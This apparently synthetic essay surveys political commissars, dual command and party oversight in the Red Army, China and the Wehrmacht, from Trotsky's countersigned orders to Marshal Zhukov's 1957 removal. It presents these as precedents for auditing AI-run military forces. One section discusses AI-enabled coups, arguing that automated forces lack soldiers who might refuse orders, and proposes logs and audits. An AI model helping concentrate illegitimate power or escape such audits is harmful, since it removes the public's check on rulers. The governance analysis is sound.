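# Political Commissars and Party Control of Armies as Precedents for Auditing AI Forces

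## Why rulers place overseers inside their armies

A political commissar is a representative of the ruling party who serves in a military unit beside its commander and holds equal authority, including a say over orders. The best-known commissars served in the Red Army, which the Bolsheviks founded in 1918. Other communist movements, above all the Chinese, adopted and altered the idea. During the French Revolution, the National Convention had already sent its own deputies to the front as "representatives on mission" to watch the generals. Late in the Second World War, Nazi Germany created its own political post in the Wehrmacht, its armed forces. These people had different titles and very unequal powers, but all of them can be called overseers. An overseer is a person or body that a ruler places inside an armed force and that answers to someone other than the unit's commander.

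### The guardianship problem

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. One speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *American Perspectives on Civil-Military Relations and Democracy* traced this worry to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates warns that the guardians who defend a city are also a potential threat to it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Rulers fear a coup, a sudden and unlawful seizure of power by people inside the state, usually officers. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups account for more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

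A ruler can avoid the problem by keeping the army weak, or by having none, as Costa Rica does. Most rulers have enemies and cannot take that risk. Some build a second armed force to balance the first. Others give commands to people who would lose most if the regime fell, as Saddam Hussein did by drawing heavily on his own Sunni Arab minority. Rulers can also place overseers in the army. This appeals to a new regime that must use officers it did not choose, because the army keeps its strength and its experts while the ruler tries to control how they use that strength.

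A ruler has to direct his commanders while knowing less than they do. Social scientists call this a relation between a principal, who assigns a task, and an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about the work. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* presents a democracy as a chain of such relations, in which the public delegates authority to a government and the government delegates the use of force to the military. In a one-party state the chain starts with the party leadership. In both systems, the person at the top cannot see whether a unit is short of ammunition, or whether a general who calls an attack impossible is being honest, timid or disloyal. A client with a dishonest builder has a similar problem, but a ruler who dismisses a general also risks an armed response.

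McMahon and Slantchev turned the dilemma into a small mathematical model. A ruler gives a general military resources *m*, and the general has competence *θ*. Against an opponent with resources *M*, the general wins with probability *θm* / (*θm* + *M*). The ruler's own defences count as 1, and the outside threat, foreign or domestic, has size *T*. A general who stays loyal and beats the threat keeps his present benefit *b*, a number between 0 and 1. A general who attempts a coup pays a cost *c*. If the coup succeeds he still has to beat the outside threat, and only then does he enjoy the full prize, which counts as 1. Write P(1) for his chance against the ruler's defences and P(*T*) for his chance against the outside threat. He stays loyal when

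P(*T*) × *b* ≥ P(*T*) × P(1) − *c*

A grave threat makes P(*T*) small. That reduces the value of both loyalty and ruling but not the cost of a coup, so a coup is no longer worthwhile. For example, suppose *θ* = 1, *b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.1 and *m* = 3. Against a threat of 12, the general wins one time in five. Loyalty is worth 0.08 to him and a coup 0.05, so he stays loyal. Against a threat of 1, he wins three times in four. Loyalty is worth 0.30 and a coup about 0.46, so he attempts a coup.

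A strong army facing a strong enemy is therefore fairly safe for the ruler, contrary to the usual view. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the danger comes from a gap between what the ruler believes about the threat and what the general knows. Suppose the ruler arms the general for a threat of 12, but the general knows that the real figure is 1. He will use the army to overthrow her. If she gives him only a third of the resources, he stays loyal whether the threat is 12 or 1, but his chance of beating the larger threat falls from one in five to one in thirteen.

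Rulers appoint overseers to try to make a general less likely to succeed in a coup without making him less likely to defeat the enemy. The model contains no commissars, and it rules out this separation because both outcomes depend on the same resources and competence. In real armies the two can be separated to some extent. A commissar who must agree before troops leave barracks is a serious obstacle to a plot and perhaps only a nuisance in a battle, though we need the historical evidence to judge how much of one. An overseer might also narrow the gap in knowledge, but this fits the model less well, because the gap in the model concerns the enemy and commissars reported mostly on their own side.

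The overseer is also an agent, and he too knows things the ruler does not. He may come to like or fear the officers he lives with, or find that their success helps his career.

### Leaving the army alone, or making it political

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the standard names to two ways a ruler can control an army. Under objective control, as Risa Brooks summarizes it in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), civilian leaders decide when to use force and for what purpose, officers plan and run the operations, and neither interferes with the other. Officers become experts in violence and lose interest in politics, and their professional pride makes them obedient. Under subjective control, the people in power bind the army to themselves so that officers share their politics and interests. NDU Press (2015), the US National Defense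 University's publisher, describes this as "direct and continuous involvement" from above, which Huntington thought necessary for forces that were not truly professional, such as militias.

Commissars look like the purest form of subjective control, and that description fits the first years of the Soviet state. Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, accepts it for the early 1920s but argues that Soviet officers gradually adopted the regime's values, and that the relationship then came to look more like objective control. He also says that political and line officers in East Germany never clashed as much as Huntington's theory predicts. If Herspring is right, an army can move from subjective toward objective control over time.

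Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982), in *The Party in Uniform*, doubt that "civilian control" is the right question for communist states. The phrase assumes that civilian and military leaders are separate groups, and that at least one of them thinks soldiers should stay out of politics. Neither assumption held. Virtually every important official, including the generals, was a party member, so disputes between the army and the party became disputes within the party, and the generals carried the decisions back to their troops. *A Comparative Conceptualization of Civil-Military Relations* (1980) draws a similar conclusion from the sixteen communist states of the time and proposes a scale from cooperation to conflict, along which a country can move. The commissar was therefore often a party member watching other party members, rather than a civilian guarding against hostile soldiers.

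Objective control also has problems. It requires a clear line between political and military questions, and Brooks shows that this line held poorly in the 2009 American review of strategy in Afghanistan. In the accounts she cites, commanders pressed for a large new deployment while seeming to underplay the political limits on what it could achieve. Civilians who leave military matters to officers still depend on those officers for information. The historian Kohn (1997) sees civilian control as a way to put security below the larger purposes of the nation, whereas a party that sends commissars wants the army below the party and claims the right to define the nation's purposes.

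### Five things an overseer can do

The word "commissar" tends to cover several jobs that work in different ways.

- Approve an order beforehand: under a rule of countersignature, an order is valid only when a second, politically trusted person has signed it.
- Report on it afterwards: the zampolit, a Soviet deputy commander for political affairs, obeyed his commander but also answered to the political officer above.
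- Watch in secret: the special departments, Soviet secret-police sections inside military units, reported to the security service and bypassed commanders and commissars alike.
- Share the decision: in the Chinese military the party committee, the group of party members in a unit, decides its major questions collectively.
- Shape beliefs: political officers lecture, vet, discipline and encourage the troops, all of which goes under the name of political work.

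An overseer can stop an order before it does harm only if he approves or shares in the decision. This slows decisions and blurs responsibility, since a commander can always blame the other person who signed. Reporting on a commander takes little of his time, but it deters him only through fear of later consequences, which is a weak restraint if he expects to rule the country before anyone can punish him. Secret surveillance can catch a plot while it is still talk, but it also teaches officers not to speak frankly to one another, and an army like that may fight badly. Shaping beliefs is the slowest method and the hardest to check, because a man who has learned the right phrases sounds like one who believes them.

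Most real overseers combine these jobs. In the Chinese military, according to the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2025), the political officer is secretary of the unit's party committee and the commander is deputy secretary. The committee votes on major decisions, and both officers are supposed to accept the result. The political officer also has particular influence over personnel and morale. The rules allow decisions without a vote in an emergency, which weakens the check when events move quickly.

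### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Rulers have wanted overseers to do three things. The first is to prevent a coup, which communists called Bonapartism when a popular general used the army to take power from the party. The second is to enforce orders, so that a regiment attacks when told to, does not surrender or defect, and fires on a crowd if the leadership demands it. The third is to maintain morale, so that soldiers believe in the war and do not desert.

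These aims concern different people. A coup involves a few senior officers with troops near the capital, carrying out orders involves every commander every day, and morale mainly concerns ordinary soldiers. Success in one aim is therefore weak evidence of success in the others. A division may fight well for a general who is planning to overthrow the government, and fear that keeps an army from plotting may also keep it from retreating in time. A measure that helps one aim can even hurt another, as when requiring a second signature on every order makes a plot harder but slows a counter-attack.

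The coup record of communist states does not by itself show that commissars prevented coups. Perlmutter and LeoGrande wrote in 1982 that no army had ever overthrown a ruling Marxist-Leninist party. But Colton (1979) set out to explain why the Soviet Union had gone six decades without a military takeover, and concluded that the party organs inside the army had come to have few of the features of an effective means of control. Something else may have kept the generals loyal, such as shared party membership or satisfaction with their budgets.

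### The main cases in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1918 | The Bolshevik government attaches commissars to Red Army units, many of which former tsarist officers command. |
| 1920s | The Red Army moves by stages towards unity of command, in which one commander holds full authority and responsibility. |
| 1929 | The Chinese Communists, meeting at Gutian, confirm the party's authority over their army. |
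| 1937–1942 | Stalin restores the commissars during his purge of the army, drops them in 1940, brings them back after the German invasion of 1941 and abolishes them in October 1942. |
| 1943–1944 | Hitler orders National Socialist leadership officers into the Wehrmacht in December 1943; German officers try to kill him the following July. |
| 1957 | The Soviet party leadership removes Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister and war hero, whom it accuses of weakening party work in the army. |
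| 1989 | The Chinese leadership sends the army into Beijing against protesters, and at least one senior commander refuses to lead his troops in. |
| 1991 | The Soviet Communist Party loses power, and its political apparatus in the army goes with it. |
| 2020s | Xi Jinping removes a series of senior Chinese officers, among them the head of the army's own political department. |

The Soviet case is especially useful because one army changed its arrangements several times within twenty-five years. Stalin brought the commissars back when he distrusted his officers or when the front was collapsing, and the army returned to single command when fighting efficiently seemed to matter more. The Wehrmacht had political officers who indoctrinated troops but could not veto commanders' orders. China has kept both the political officer and the party committee vote to the present day.

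### Why the question has returned

Rulers designed all these devices for armies made of people. A general who wants to seize a capital needs colonels to pass on his orders, drivers to move the vehicles and soldiers willing to shoot, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody. No ruler had to design this check, and it has protected the public from rulers as well as rulers from generals. Automated forces, meaning military or police units in which AI systems carry out most of the sensing, deciding or use of force, need far fewer such people, a concern that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. An article from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences lists artificial intelligence among the sources of threat that blur the line between military and civilian life and strain older ideas of civilian control. If AI systems will not refuse orders, somebody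 has to check what they are told to do and what they did. The usual proposals are a log, which is a record made as events happen, and an audit, which is an examination by someone other than the operator. Whoever reads the logs will hold a position similar to the commissar's, with some of his powers and perhaps his temptations, and may answer to a ruler, a party or the public.

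## Countersigned orders and dual command in the Red Army, 1918 to 1942

In the spring of 1918 the Bolsheviks needed officers and had very few of their own. The men who knew how to move and supply a large army were former tsarist generals and colonels, many of whom doubted that the new government would last. Leon Trotsky, the People's Commissar (in effect, minister) for Military Affairs, decided to employ them under supervision. In a speech to the Soviet legislature on 22 April, published as *The Red Army* (1918), he said that a command staff drawn from the working class would have been better but did not exist, so the government had to "bisect the authority of the military leader". The officer, whom the Bolsheviks called a military specialist, would direct the fighting, while a commissar would handle politics and watch for treachery.

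### What the second signature meant

Trotsky had defined the commissar's post two weeks earlier, in a decree of 6 April translated as *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918). The commissar took part in everything the commander did, received the same reports and countersigned his orders. At the higher levels, a Military Council of officers and commissars issued the orders, which were valid only if at least one commissar had signed them alongside the military members.

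By signing an operational order, the commissar vouched that the officer had issued it for military rather than counterrevolutionary reasons, but not that the plan was good. If he disliked a purely military instruction, he could only report his dissatisfaction to the Military Council above him. He could countermand an order only if he had grounds to believe that its author meant to help the enemies of the revolution. If an operation ordered in good faith failed, the commander alone was responsible.

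Suppose that a council of one officer and two commissars is defending a railway bridge, and the officer wants to withdraw overnight to a ridge behind it. Under the decree, his order would go through these steps:

1. Reports from the front reach the officer and the commissars alike, so he cannot easily invent an enemy advance.
2. The officer decides to withdraw and drafts the order in the commissars' presence. The military decision belongs to him.
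3. A commissar reads the draft and considers the officer's motive. Does he want to save the regiment, or to hand over the bridge?
4. If the commissar sees no sign of treachery, he signs. The order now has the force of law and the troops must obey it "at any cost".
5. If he sees no treachery but thinks the withdrawal is a blunder, he still has to let it go ahead. He sends his objection to the higher council, whose answer may arrive after the regiment has left the bridge.
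6. If he has grounds to suspect treachery, he countermands the order. Without any commissar's signature it is invalid in any case.
7. Once a commissar has signed, he must see that the troops carry out the order to the letter. If he connives at disobedience, he faces dismissal and prosecution.

The decree has no rule for when one commissar signs and the other suspects treason. A more serious weakness is that the third step requires a layman to judge an expert's motives from the expert's own plan. A competent traitor would choose a retreat that looked prudent, and a commissar who could see through it would know enough about tactics to command the regiment himself. A nervous commissar could also stop a sensible withdrawal. Motive was easier to judge in a coup, since an officer would struggle to find a military reason for marching on the capital.

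The signature also helped the commander. Trotsky told the legislature that the commissar's name on an order guaranteed to soldiers and workers that it had a military aim and was not a trick. Russian soldiers had recently thrown off the authority of their old officers and had little reason to obey a tsarist colonel. They were more likely to obey him if a commissar had signed the order too.

In an autumn 1918 essay reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, Trotsky wrote that outside operations the commander and commissar had practically identical rights over administration and supply, while the commissar led political education. Smaller disputes went up the chain of command for arbitration, but if the two disagreed on essential matters day after day, their superiors would have to remove one of them. Trotsky mocked the "grumbler-commissar", who arrived in a regiment determined to put everything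 right before he knew anything about it.

Trotsky was less clear about how far a commissar could involve himself in the fighting, and a commissar could quote him in favour of either interfering or keeping out. In April he had told the legislature that commissars had strict instructions neither to delay operational orders nor to countermand them, which is hard to reconcile with the exception for treason in his own decree. In the autumn essay he insisted that there "cannot be two commanders at once", but also that nobody had ever forbidden a commissar to interfere in a commander's arrangements. The commissar could advise and supervise how the troops carried out an order.

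### Who answered for a defeat

The limit on the commissar's responsibility was tested within four months. In August 1918, as the Red Army fought to retake Kazan, on the Volga, Trotsky warned that if a unit retreated without orders, "the first to be shot will be the commissar", and the commander would be next. *The Fight for Kazan* (1918) contains this order and another of 30 August, in which he announced that twenty deserters condemned by a field court had been shot by firing squad the day before, starting with commanders and commissars who had abandoned their positions. *The shootings of Trofimovsky, Panteleev and Gneuchev*, an account unsympathetic to Trotsky, covers a notorious case from the same campaign, in which a court condemned both a regiment's commander and its commissar, Panteleev.

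Strictly speaking, these threats were consistent with the decree, because a unit that retreats without orders is disobeying, and the commissar had always been responsible for obedience. An order to the Southern Front in the same year went further. It held both the commander and the commissar guilty if their unit "retreats instead of advancing", with no exception for a unit that was defeated (*The Military Writings of Leon Trotsky*, 1918).

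In the example of the bridge, the commissar is supposed to judge only whether the officer is loyal. But if he may be shot because the regiment fell back, he has a strong reason to argue about tactics and to hesitate before signing any order to withdraw, even a wise one. Such threats pushed commissars towards sharing command in practice, although the decree gave the decision to the officer.

### Five changes in seventeen years

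In *Order No.82* (1919), Trotsky called commissars "not a permanent institution" and predicted that one person would do the jobs of both commander and commissar once the army had trained enough commanders of its own. The army began the change six years later. *The Soviet Armed Forces* (Tyushkevich, 1978), an official Soviet history, blames the delay on a shortage of commanders who were both qualified and politically reliable.

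On 2 March 1925 the Revolutionary Military Council, the army's governing board, ordered unity of command in two forms. Under full unity of command, a commander who belonged to the party did the work of both commander and commissar, with a political officer to assist him. Under partial unity of command, the commander controlled combat training, administration and supply, while a commissar directed party work and shared responsibility for the unit's readiness to fight. A statute of November 1928 limited the remaining commissars to party work and the political state of the troops. By then, according to Tyushkevich, 84 per cent of corps commanders held sole command, as did 74 per cent of division commanders, 48 per cent of regimental commanders and 42 per cent of commanders below regimental level.

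Party membership partly explains these figures. In 1926, 85 per cent of corps commanders belonged to the party, but only about half of regimental commanders did. The party had also removed Trotsky's supporters from the army administration before the change, and many former political workers were moving through the military schools into command posts. So the party gave sole command mostly to men it already regarded as its own. Tyushkevich wrote to celebrate the party's leadership and presents the reform as steady progress, so his account of the party's motives deserves more caution than his percentages.

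The Soviet government restored military commissars in 1937, in peacetime, as Stalin was beginning to purge his officer corps. The government gazette of 25 May, reproduced in the Presidential Library's *Collection of laws and regulations of the Workers' and Peasants' Government* (1937), announced the commissars together with new Military Councils for the military districts. A statute on the commissars' duties followed on 15 August. Bruz (2025), in *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians*, found that Western historians connect the restoration with the coming repressions and stress the commissar's role as a supervisor. Their view stayed the same over time, while Soviet historians' assessments changed with the date of publication.

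On 12 August 1940, a decree replaced commissars with deputies for political affairs and made the commander "the absolute director of troops", responsible for political work as well. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) gives the government's reasons, which were that the institution of commissars had "already fulfilled its basic tasks" and that commanders had grown much stronger in recent years. The purge had removed many experienced commanders during those years. Supervision moved up to the Military Councils of armies and districts, which were ordered to check political work in the formations below them every day.

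This lasted eleven months. On 16 July 1941, less than four weeks after the German invasion, the government brought commissars back into every regiment and division and placed political instructors in the companies. It explained in *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), from the same archive, that the war had "fundamentally changed the conditions of work in the Red Army", that political workers could no longer confine themselves to propaganda, and that overworked commanders needed their help. The decree compared the situation to the Civil War and did not mention distrust of the officers.

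The decree of 9 October 1942, which the archive publishes as *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), was franker. It admitted that the system "grew up on the soil of a certain distrust for the commanding cadres", though it applied this only to the old tsarist specialists and did not mention the restorations of 1937 and 1941. It argued that Soviet commanders had now proved their devotion in battle, that commissars were in "a false position", and that they could become "a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops". The decree abolished the post, made commanders alone responsible for military and political life, and again gave them political deputies, forerunners of the later zampolit.

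### How the commissar of 1941 differed from the commissar of 1918

In 1918 the commissar vouched for the commander's motive and left responsibility for the operation's success to him. In 1941 the commissar bore full responsibility, "equally with the commander", for every military task the unit received and for its readiness to fight to the last drop of blood.

The direction of the supervision also changed. Trotsky's commissar examined the commander's own orders for signs of treason before they went down to the troops. The opening articles of the 1941 regulation required the commissar to exercise "rigid control" over how the unit fulfilled the instructions of the high command. He also had to strengthen the authority of any commander who fought honourably, and Stalin wanted him to be the "father and the soul" of his regiment. His main tasks were to make the unit obey and to keep up its morale,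 and preventing a coup was a minor one.

Shared responsibility gives a commissar a reason to take his military duties seriously, but also a reason to hide failures. In 1918, planning was by decree the commander's business, so if a division lost a town, its commissar could report that the commander had planned badly. A commissar in 1941 would also have had to explain his own actions. Superiors may therefore learn less from a commissar who shares the blame, though he can still accuse the commander first.

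### What the fighting of 1941 and 1942 can show

Critics of dual command say it caused delays, blurred responsibility and made officers timid. Its defenders say commissars kept troops fighting in desperate conditions. All of these effects are plausible, but the war makes them hard to measure.

Dual command did not cause the Red Army's disasters in the first weeks of the German invasion. When Germany attacked on 22 June 1941, the Red Army had been under unity of command for ten months, and its commanders had political deputies rather than commissars of equal authority. By the time the commissars returned on 16 July, German troops had taken Minsk and reached Smolensk. The defeats do not support the case for unity of command either, because the sole commanders of June 1941 lost whole armies. The surprise of the attack and the condition of the officer corps mattered far more than who signed the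 orders.

The army fought under dual command for the next fifteen months. It lost the encirclement battle at Kiev in September 1941, drove the Germans back from Moscow that winter, and retreated to the Volga and the Caucasus in the summer of 1942. Less than six weeks after the abolition of dual command, it launched the counter-offensive at Stalingrad. That success is weak evidence for unity of command, because the government had also changed its commanders, equipment and plans in the meantime, and the Germans had overstretched their front.

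An ideal test would compare regiments with and without commissars in the same battles. The decree of July 1941 makes this impossible for the period that matters most, because it applied to every regiment and division at once, at the front and in the rear. In the late 1920s some commanders had sole authority while others still shared it, but there was no major war in which to compare them.

The best evidence that commissars caused delay is the decree that abolished them. It carries some weight because governments rarely admit that their own wartime institutions get in the way of running the troops. But the decree says only that commissars "can become" a drag, and it gives no example of an order that arrived late. It was also justifying a decision already taken. A second officer with equal responsibility probably slowed some decisions, especially decisions to withdraw, but the decree does not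 show how many or by how much.

On 4 December 1941, Stalin's defence commissariat issued an order complaining of frequent "illegal repressions and gross abuse of power" by individual commanders and commissars against their subordinates (translated in Eastern Front Docs, *Order 0391*, 2023). One colonel had shot a junior sergeant who was slow to get out of a vehicle because of an injured hand. A commissar with authority equal to the commander's should have been well placed to stop such abuses, and some surely did. But the order lists commissars among the offenders, so having a commissar in the unit did not reliably protect soldiers from the commander. The order concerns individual crimes and does not show how common they were.

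The evidence on initiative points mainly to the purge of 1937 and 1938. An article in Small Wars Journal, citing the Russian scholar Andrei Kokoshin, argues that the purges drained the army of expertise and left officers afraid of punishment if they failed to follow every command to the letter, so the army of 1941 lacked initiative. Commissars returned in the same year that the purge began, so for 1937 to 1940 it is hard to separate a commander's fear of the police from his fear of the commissar beside him. The ten months before the invasion help a little, because officers then had no commissars with equal authority. If officers were still timid in June 1941, the purge was enough to make them so, although commissars may have made the timidity worse later.

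The German army believed that commissars stiffened Soviet resistance. Its high command called them "the real bearers of resistance" in the order of 6 June 1941, which Yad Vashem's *Extract From the Commissar's Order for "Operation Barbarossa"* (1941) reproduces. The phrase is weak evidence of the commissars' effect, because the high command wrote it sixteen days before the invasion, when it had seen no commissar in action in this war. The Soviet government had also replaced the commissars in its regiments and divisions with deputies in August 1940.

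The German Commissar Order also makes steadfastness hard to interpret. Bernheim, in *The Commissar Order and the Seventeenth German Army*, explains that it required front-line formations to immediately execute any political commissars found among their prisoners. A commissar who knew this had nothing to gain by surrendering. If he urged his surrounded regiment to fight on, he might have been a convinced communist, afraid of his own superiors, or expecting the Germans to shoot him. A historian who found that units with active commissars surrendered less often would still have to work out which of these motives was responsible.

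### Military need or the regime's fear

Soviet governments always gave military or administrative reasons for the changes. The timing supports them in some cases more than others.

The restoration of commissars in 1937 is the clearest case of fear, since there was no front to save and Stalin was just turning on his generals. The abolition of 1940 followed the purge and a costly war against Finland that had exposed the army's weaknesses. Stalin may have felt safer with his new commanders, or he may have seen that they needed more authority to fight well. The reform of 1925 also followed a rise in political confidence, as the party had brought many commanders into its ranks.

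The July 1941 decree is harder to classify. The army did need men who could rally broken units, and the government's claim that commanders were overburdened is believable. But a deputy can organise supplies, talk to the troops and take over if the commander is killed, all without being the commander's equal. Giving the political worker equal responsibility and telling him to enforce the high command's orders makes more sense if the government also feared that commanders would retreat or surrender. The decree's comparison with the Civil War supports this reading, since the commissars of that war had supervised officers whom the party did not trust.

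The abolition of the commissars in October 1942 is the best evidence for military need as a motive. A government that cared only about treason would hardly have removed them while the Germans were in Stalingrad. Time's *No More Commissars* reported that the decree would provide thousands of new officers to replace those who had died during the summer, and the decree did order faster transfers of political workers to command posts. The government had come to trust its officers more, or at least said so. Stalin gave up the commissar's share in command, but the political deputies still reported upwards and the special departments still worked inside the units, so he had other ways of finding out what his commanders were doing.

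## Political officers with their own reporting line, and the removal of Zhukov

After the decree of October 1942, the political officer beside each Soviet commander was a deputy, or zampolit, and orders did not need his signature. The commander could overrule his deputy on the spot, but had no control over the zampolit of the next formation up, who had appointed the deputy and received his reports.

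### One deputy, two superiors

The CIA's *Party-Military Relations in the USSR and the Fall of Marshal Zhukov* (1959), a staff study based on Soviet newspapers, broadcasts and the reports of diplomats and journalists, describes the system of political officers, or zampolits, in the 1950s. A regiment's zampolit took orders from its commanding colonel but also answered to the division's zampolit, and he appointed the zampolits of the regiment's battalions.

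The Main Political Administration was at the top of the political officers' reporting line. It was part of the defence ministry, so its head reported to the minister, but it was also a department of the party's Central Committee. If the minister and the party leaders disagreed about the administration, the party leaders decided.

The zampolit was responsible for all political affairs in his unit, a category with no clear limits. Discipline and morale affect how well soldiers shoot, so a zampolit who cared about morale soon took an interest in training. CIA analysts thought his double subordination often led him to interfere in the commander's work, especially training.

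The unit's party organisation was a separate body made up of the party members in a battalion, regiment or division. They formally elected a secretary whom the zampolit had nominated. The organisation spread propaganda, supported discipline and looked after the soldiers' welfare under the zampolit's direction. It had no right to check how the commander carried out the orders he received, whereas one of the main jobs of the party organisation in a Soviet factory was to check that the managers carried out party and government directives.

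Party members were nevertheless supposed to criticise one another at party meetings, and the commander was usually a member too. It was unclear how far they could criticise him for what he had done as commander. Marshal Georgy Zhukov tried to settle that question in the commanders' favour.

### What a party meeting could criticise

Zhukov, the war hero, became defence minister in February 1955. Soon afterwards he apparently issued a secret order that forbade party meetings to criticise how commanders performed their "service duties". The CIA inferred this from at least two cases in which commanders cited such an order to silence political officers. In January 1956 Zhukov told a party conference in the Moscow Military District that attempts to criticise commanders in this way deserved condemnation. Neither the party statutes nor the service regulations of 1951 gave commanders this immunity.

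"Service duties" covers almost everything an officer does at work. On 27 April 1957 the Central Committee issued new Instructions to the party organisations in the army and navy, which instead barred party meetings from criticising commanders' "orders and commands". Zhukov had probably asked for a written rule himself, and in the spring and early summer neither the ministry nor the party treated the Instructions as a defeat for him.

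An example shows the difference between the two phrases. Suppose a colonel orders a night march, half the trucks break down and one company gets lost. Under Zhukov's rule, the party meeting cannot discuss any of this. Under a narrow reading of the Instructions, members cannot say that the colonel was wrong to order the march, but they can say that he neglected the trucks, that nobody taught the company to read a map, and that he was rude to his sergeants. A determined critic could therefore attack almost any order by criticizing its results.

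The narrow reading prevailed during the summer. The military press began to urge commanders to invite criticism. On 12 September the army newspaper *Red Star* carried an article by the political chief of the Far Eastern Military District, who praised a party meeting for rebuking a commander named Silantev. Silantev's offences included calling subordinates out of a party meeting without special need. Shortly before Zhukov's removal, party publications stressed that the exemption covered only formal orders, written or spoken. After it, speakers at party meetings claimed that the Central Committee had written the Instructions to undo the harm Zhukov had done. The CIA's analysts found no sign that anyone had understood them that way in the spring.

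The quarrel was about the scope of a review, meaning what a reviewer may examine and comment on. A meeting of the same members could be a real check on the colonel or none at all, depending on how someone defined "orders and commands". The party leadership controlled the newspapers that explained the phrase, so it could widen the scope without changing the text.

Zhukov also tried to change the work of political officers. In October 1955 *Red Star* announced that political classes would include many more military themes and that platoon leaders would teach them. In March 1956 the ministry ordered political workers to undergo military training and made their commanders responsible for it. The following month Zhukov told a conference of political officers that their propaganda had little to do with the real conditions of the troops, that their sections were overstaffed, and that the Main Political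 Administration had not called such a meeting for seven years.

Zhukov wanted smaller zampolit staffs and more work for the ordinary party organisations. This would have left commanders with less to fear, because the zampolit could question their decisions and the party organisations could not. The plan could still pass for an effort to strengthen the party in the army. The CIA's analysts thought that it would eventually have put the Main Political Administration under the ministry alone.

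### How Zheltov went over the minister's head

Colonel General Aleksei Zheltov, a party official with no experience of field command, headed the Main Political Administration. Zhukov, the defence minister, treated him as a subordinate and publicly criticised his work in April 1956 and March 1957.

In June 1957 Zhukov also rose above Zheltov in the party. Nikita Khrushchev, the party's First Secretary, had lost his majority in the Presidium, the small group that ruled the country (at other times called the Politburo). According to Mark Kramer, who studied the declassified Central Committee records for the Cold War International History Project, only three of the ten other full members supported Khrushchev during the meetings of 18 to 21 June. Khrushchev forced the leadership to call a session of the whole Central Committee, which took his side and condemned his opponents as an "anti-party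 group". Because Zhukov had backed Khrushchev, the Central Committee made Zhukov a full member of the Presidium, a rank no career soldier had held before, while Zheltov was not a member of the Central Committee.

The two men then quarrelled over how to explain these events to the troops. An American correspondent in Moscow heard that they had clashed in August over the lectures on the June meeting, and that Zhukov had accused Zheltov of insubordination. Zheltov complained to Khrushchev, who asked Mikhail Suslov, another Presidium member, to look into it. Zhukov told Suslov to keep out of defence affairs. In another correspondent's version, Zhukov thought that reading the party's letter about the anti-party group to the occupation troops would harm discipline. A senior subordinate, presumably Zheltov, had it read anyway, and Zhukov dismissed him. Both stories are second-hand, but in both the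 complaint went past Zhukov to the party leadership.

Khrushchev later accused Zhukov of forbidding his subordinates to contact the Central Committee. Khrushchev also said that General Shtemenko had lost his post as head of military intelligence for reporting only to Zhukov. The London *Daily Worker* reported from Moscow that Zhukov had cut off political officers in particular. He could hardly have done the same to the senior commanders, several of whom sat on the Central Committee. No political officer did, so they depended on the Main Political Administration to pass on their complaints, and Zhukov could not block that route without removing Zheltov.

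A reviewer has access, as the term is used here, when he can reach someone able to overrule or dismiss the person under review, without going through that person. A regimental zampolit routinely had access because the division's zampolit could take his complaint to the division's commander. Access was much harder to get for Zheltov, the head of the Main Political Administration. Only Zhukov's colleagues in the Presidium could overrule or dismiss him, and they had just promoted him. Zheltov could reach them because his office was also a Central Committee department, and according to the CIA, he had known many of them for years.

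A reviewer's access to superiors and the scope of what he may review are of limited use without each other. A party meeting free to discuss everything can embarrass a commander, but he can ignore it if it has nobody to send its findings to. A zampolit with a direct line to his party superiors has little to report if the rules put most of the commander's conduct out of bounds. Zhukov was trying to weaken both access and scope with his order on criticism and his reported threat to dismiss Zheltov. A reviewer who has both still needs the person at the top to listen. Khrushchev owed Zhukov a great deal that summer and could have told Zheltov to obey his minister.

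On 4 October Zhukov left for an official visit to Yugoslavia, which he extended to Albania. By one account, he had promised Zheltov before leaving that he would fire him. While Zhukov was away, the Main Political Administration of the Ministry of Defence was renamed the Main Political Administration of the Soviet Army and Navy. On 19 October Zheltov reported to the Presidium. Kramer calls this report a catalyst, though he finds that the manoeuvres against Zhukov had started earlier and involved senior commanders. The Central Committee also sent a secret letter that criticised political training in the armed forces without naming Zhukov. On 24 and 25 October Khrushchev attacked him by name before the party members of the Moscow Military District.

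Zhukov landed in Moscow on 26 October and went straight to the Kremlin, where the Presidium dismissed him as defence minister. The Central Committee met two days later and removed him from both the Presidium and the Committee itself. He told the members that he had left on friendly terms with everyone three weeks before: "No one said a word to me about any problem."

### The charges

The Central Committee published its resolution on 2 November. It accused Zhukov of eliminating party control of the armed forces, building a personality cult around himself, and "adventurism" in foreign policy and in running the ministry. The records of the October meeting show the basis for these accusations.

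| Charge | What the accusers cited | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending party control of the army | He proposed to abolish the Higher Military Council, where Presidium members sat with senior commanders, and to make the Military Councils of the districts merely advisory | He had urged units to hold more political sessions, and to hold them better |
| Seeking control of the security organs | He suggested military officers as heads of the KGB and the Interior Ministry | The party leadership had itself been moving soldiers into these bodies since 1953 |
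| A cult of personality | He had allegedly interfered in a film about Stalingrad to enlarge his own part in the battle, and the army museum showed a majestic painting of him | The official glorification of Khrushchev soon went much further |
| Adventurism | He was said to favour "Open Skies", an American plan for each side to fly over the other's territory to check on disarmament | He could do little in foreign policy without openly challenging the Presidium |

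Kramer concludes that the accusers had largely contrived the charges, and that Khrushchev was removing an ally who had become inconvenient. The charges about the film and the painting do seem contrived. The charge about party control had more substance, though the resolution exaggerated it. Zhukov had tried to exempt commanders from criticism and to turn the district councils, where regional party secretaries sat with the generals, into advisory bodies.

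The CIA study finds that Zhukov objected to the mechanics of party control but never to party rule. As evidence, it cites the ministry's campaigns for better political work. In September 1955 *Red Star* called for compulsory political information sessions at least three times a week and complained that many units were neglecting them. In March 1956 Zhukov and the head of the Main Political Administration jointly signed detailed guidance on how to teach the troops the lessons of that year's party congress.

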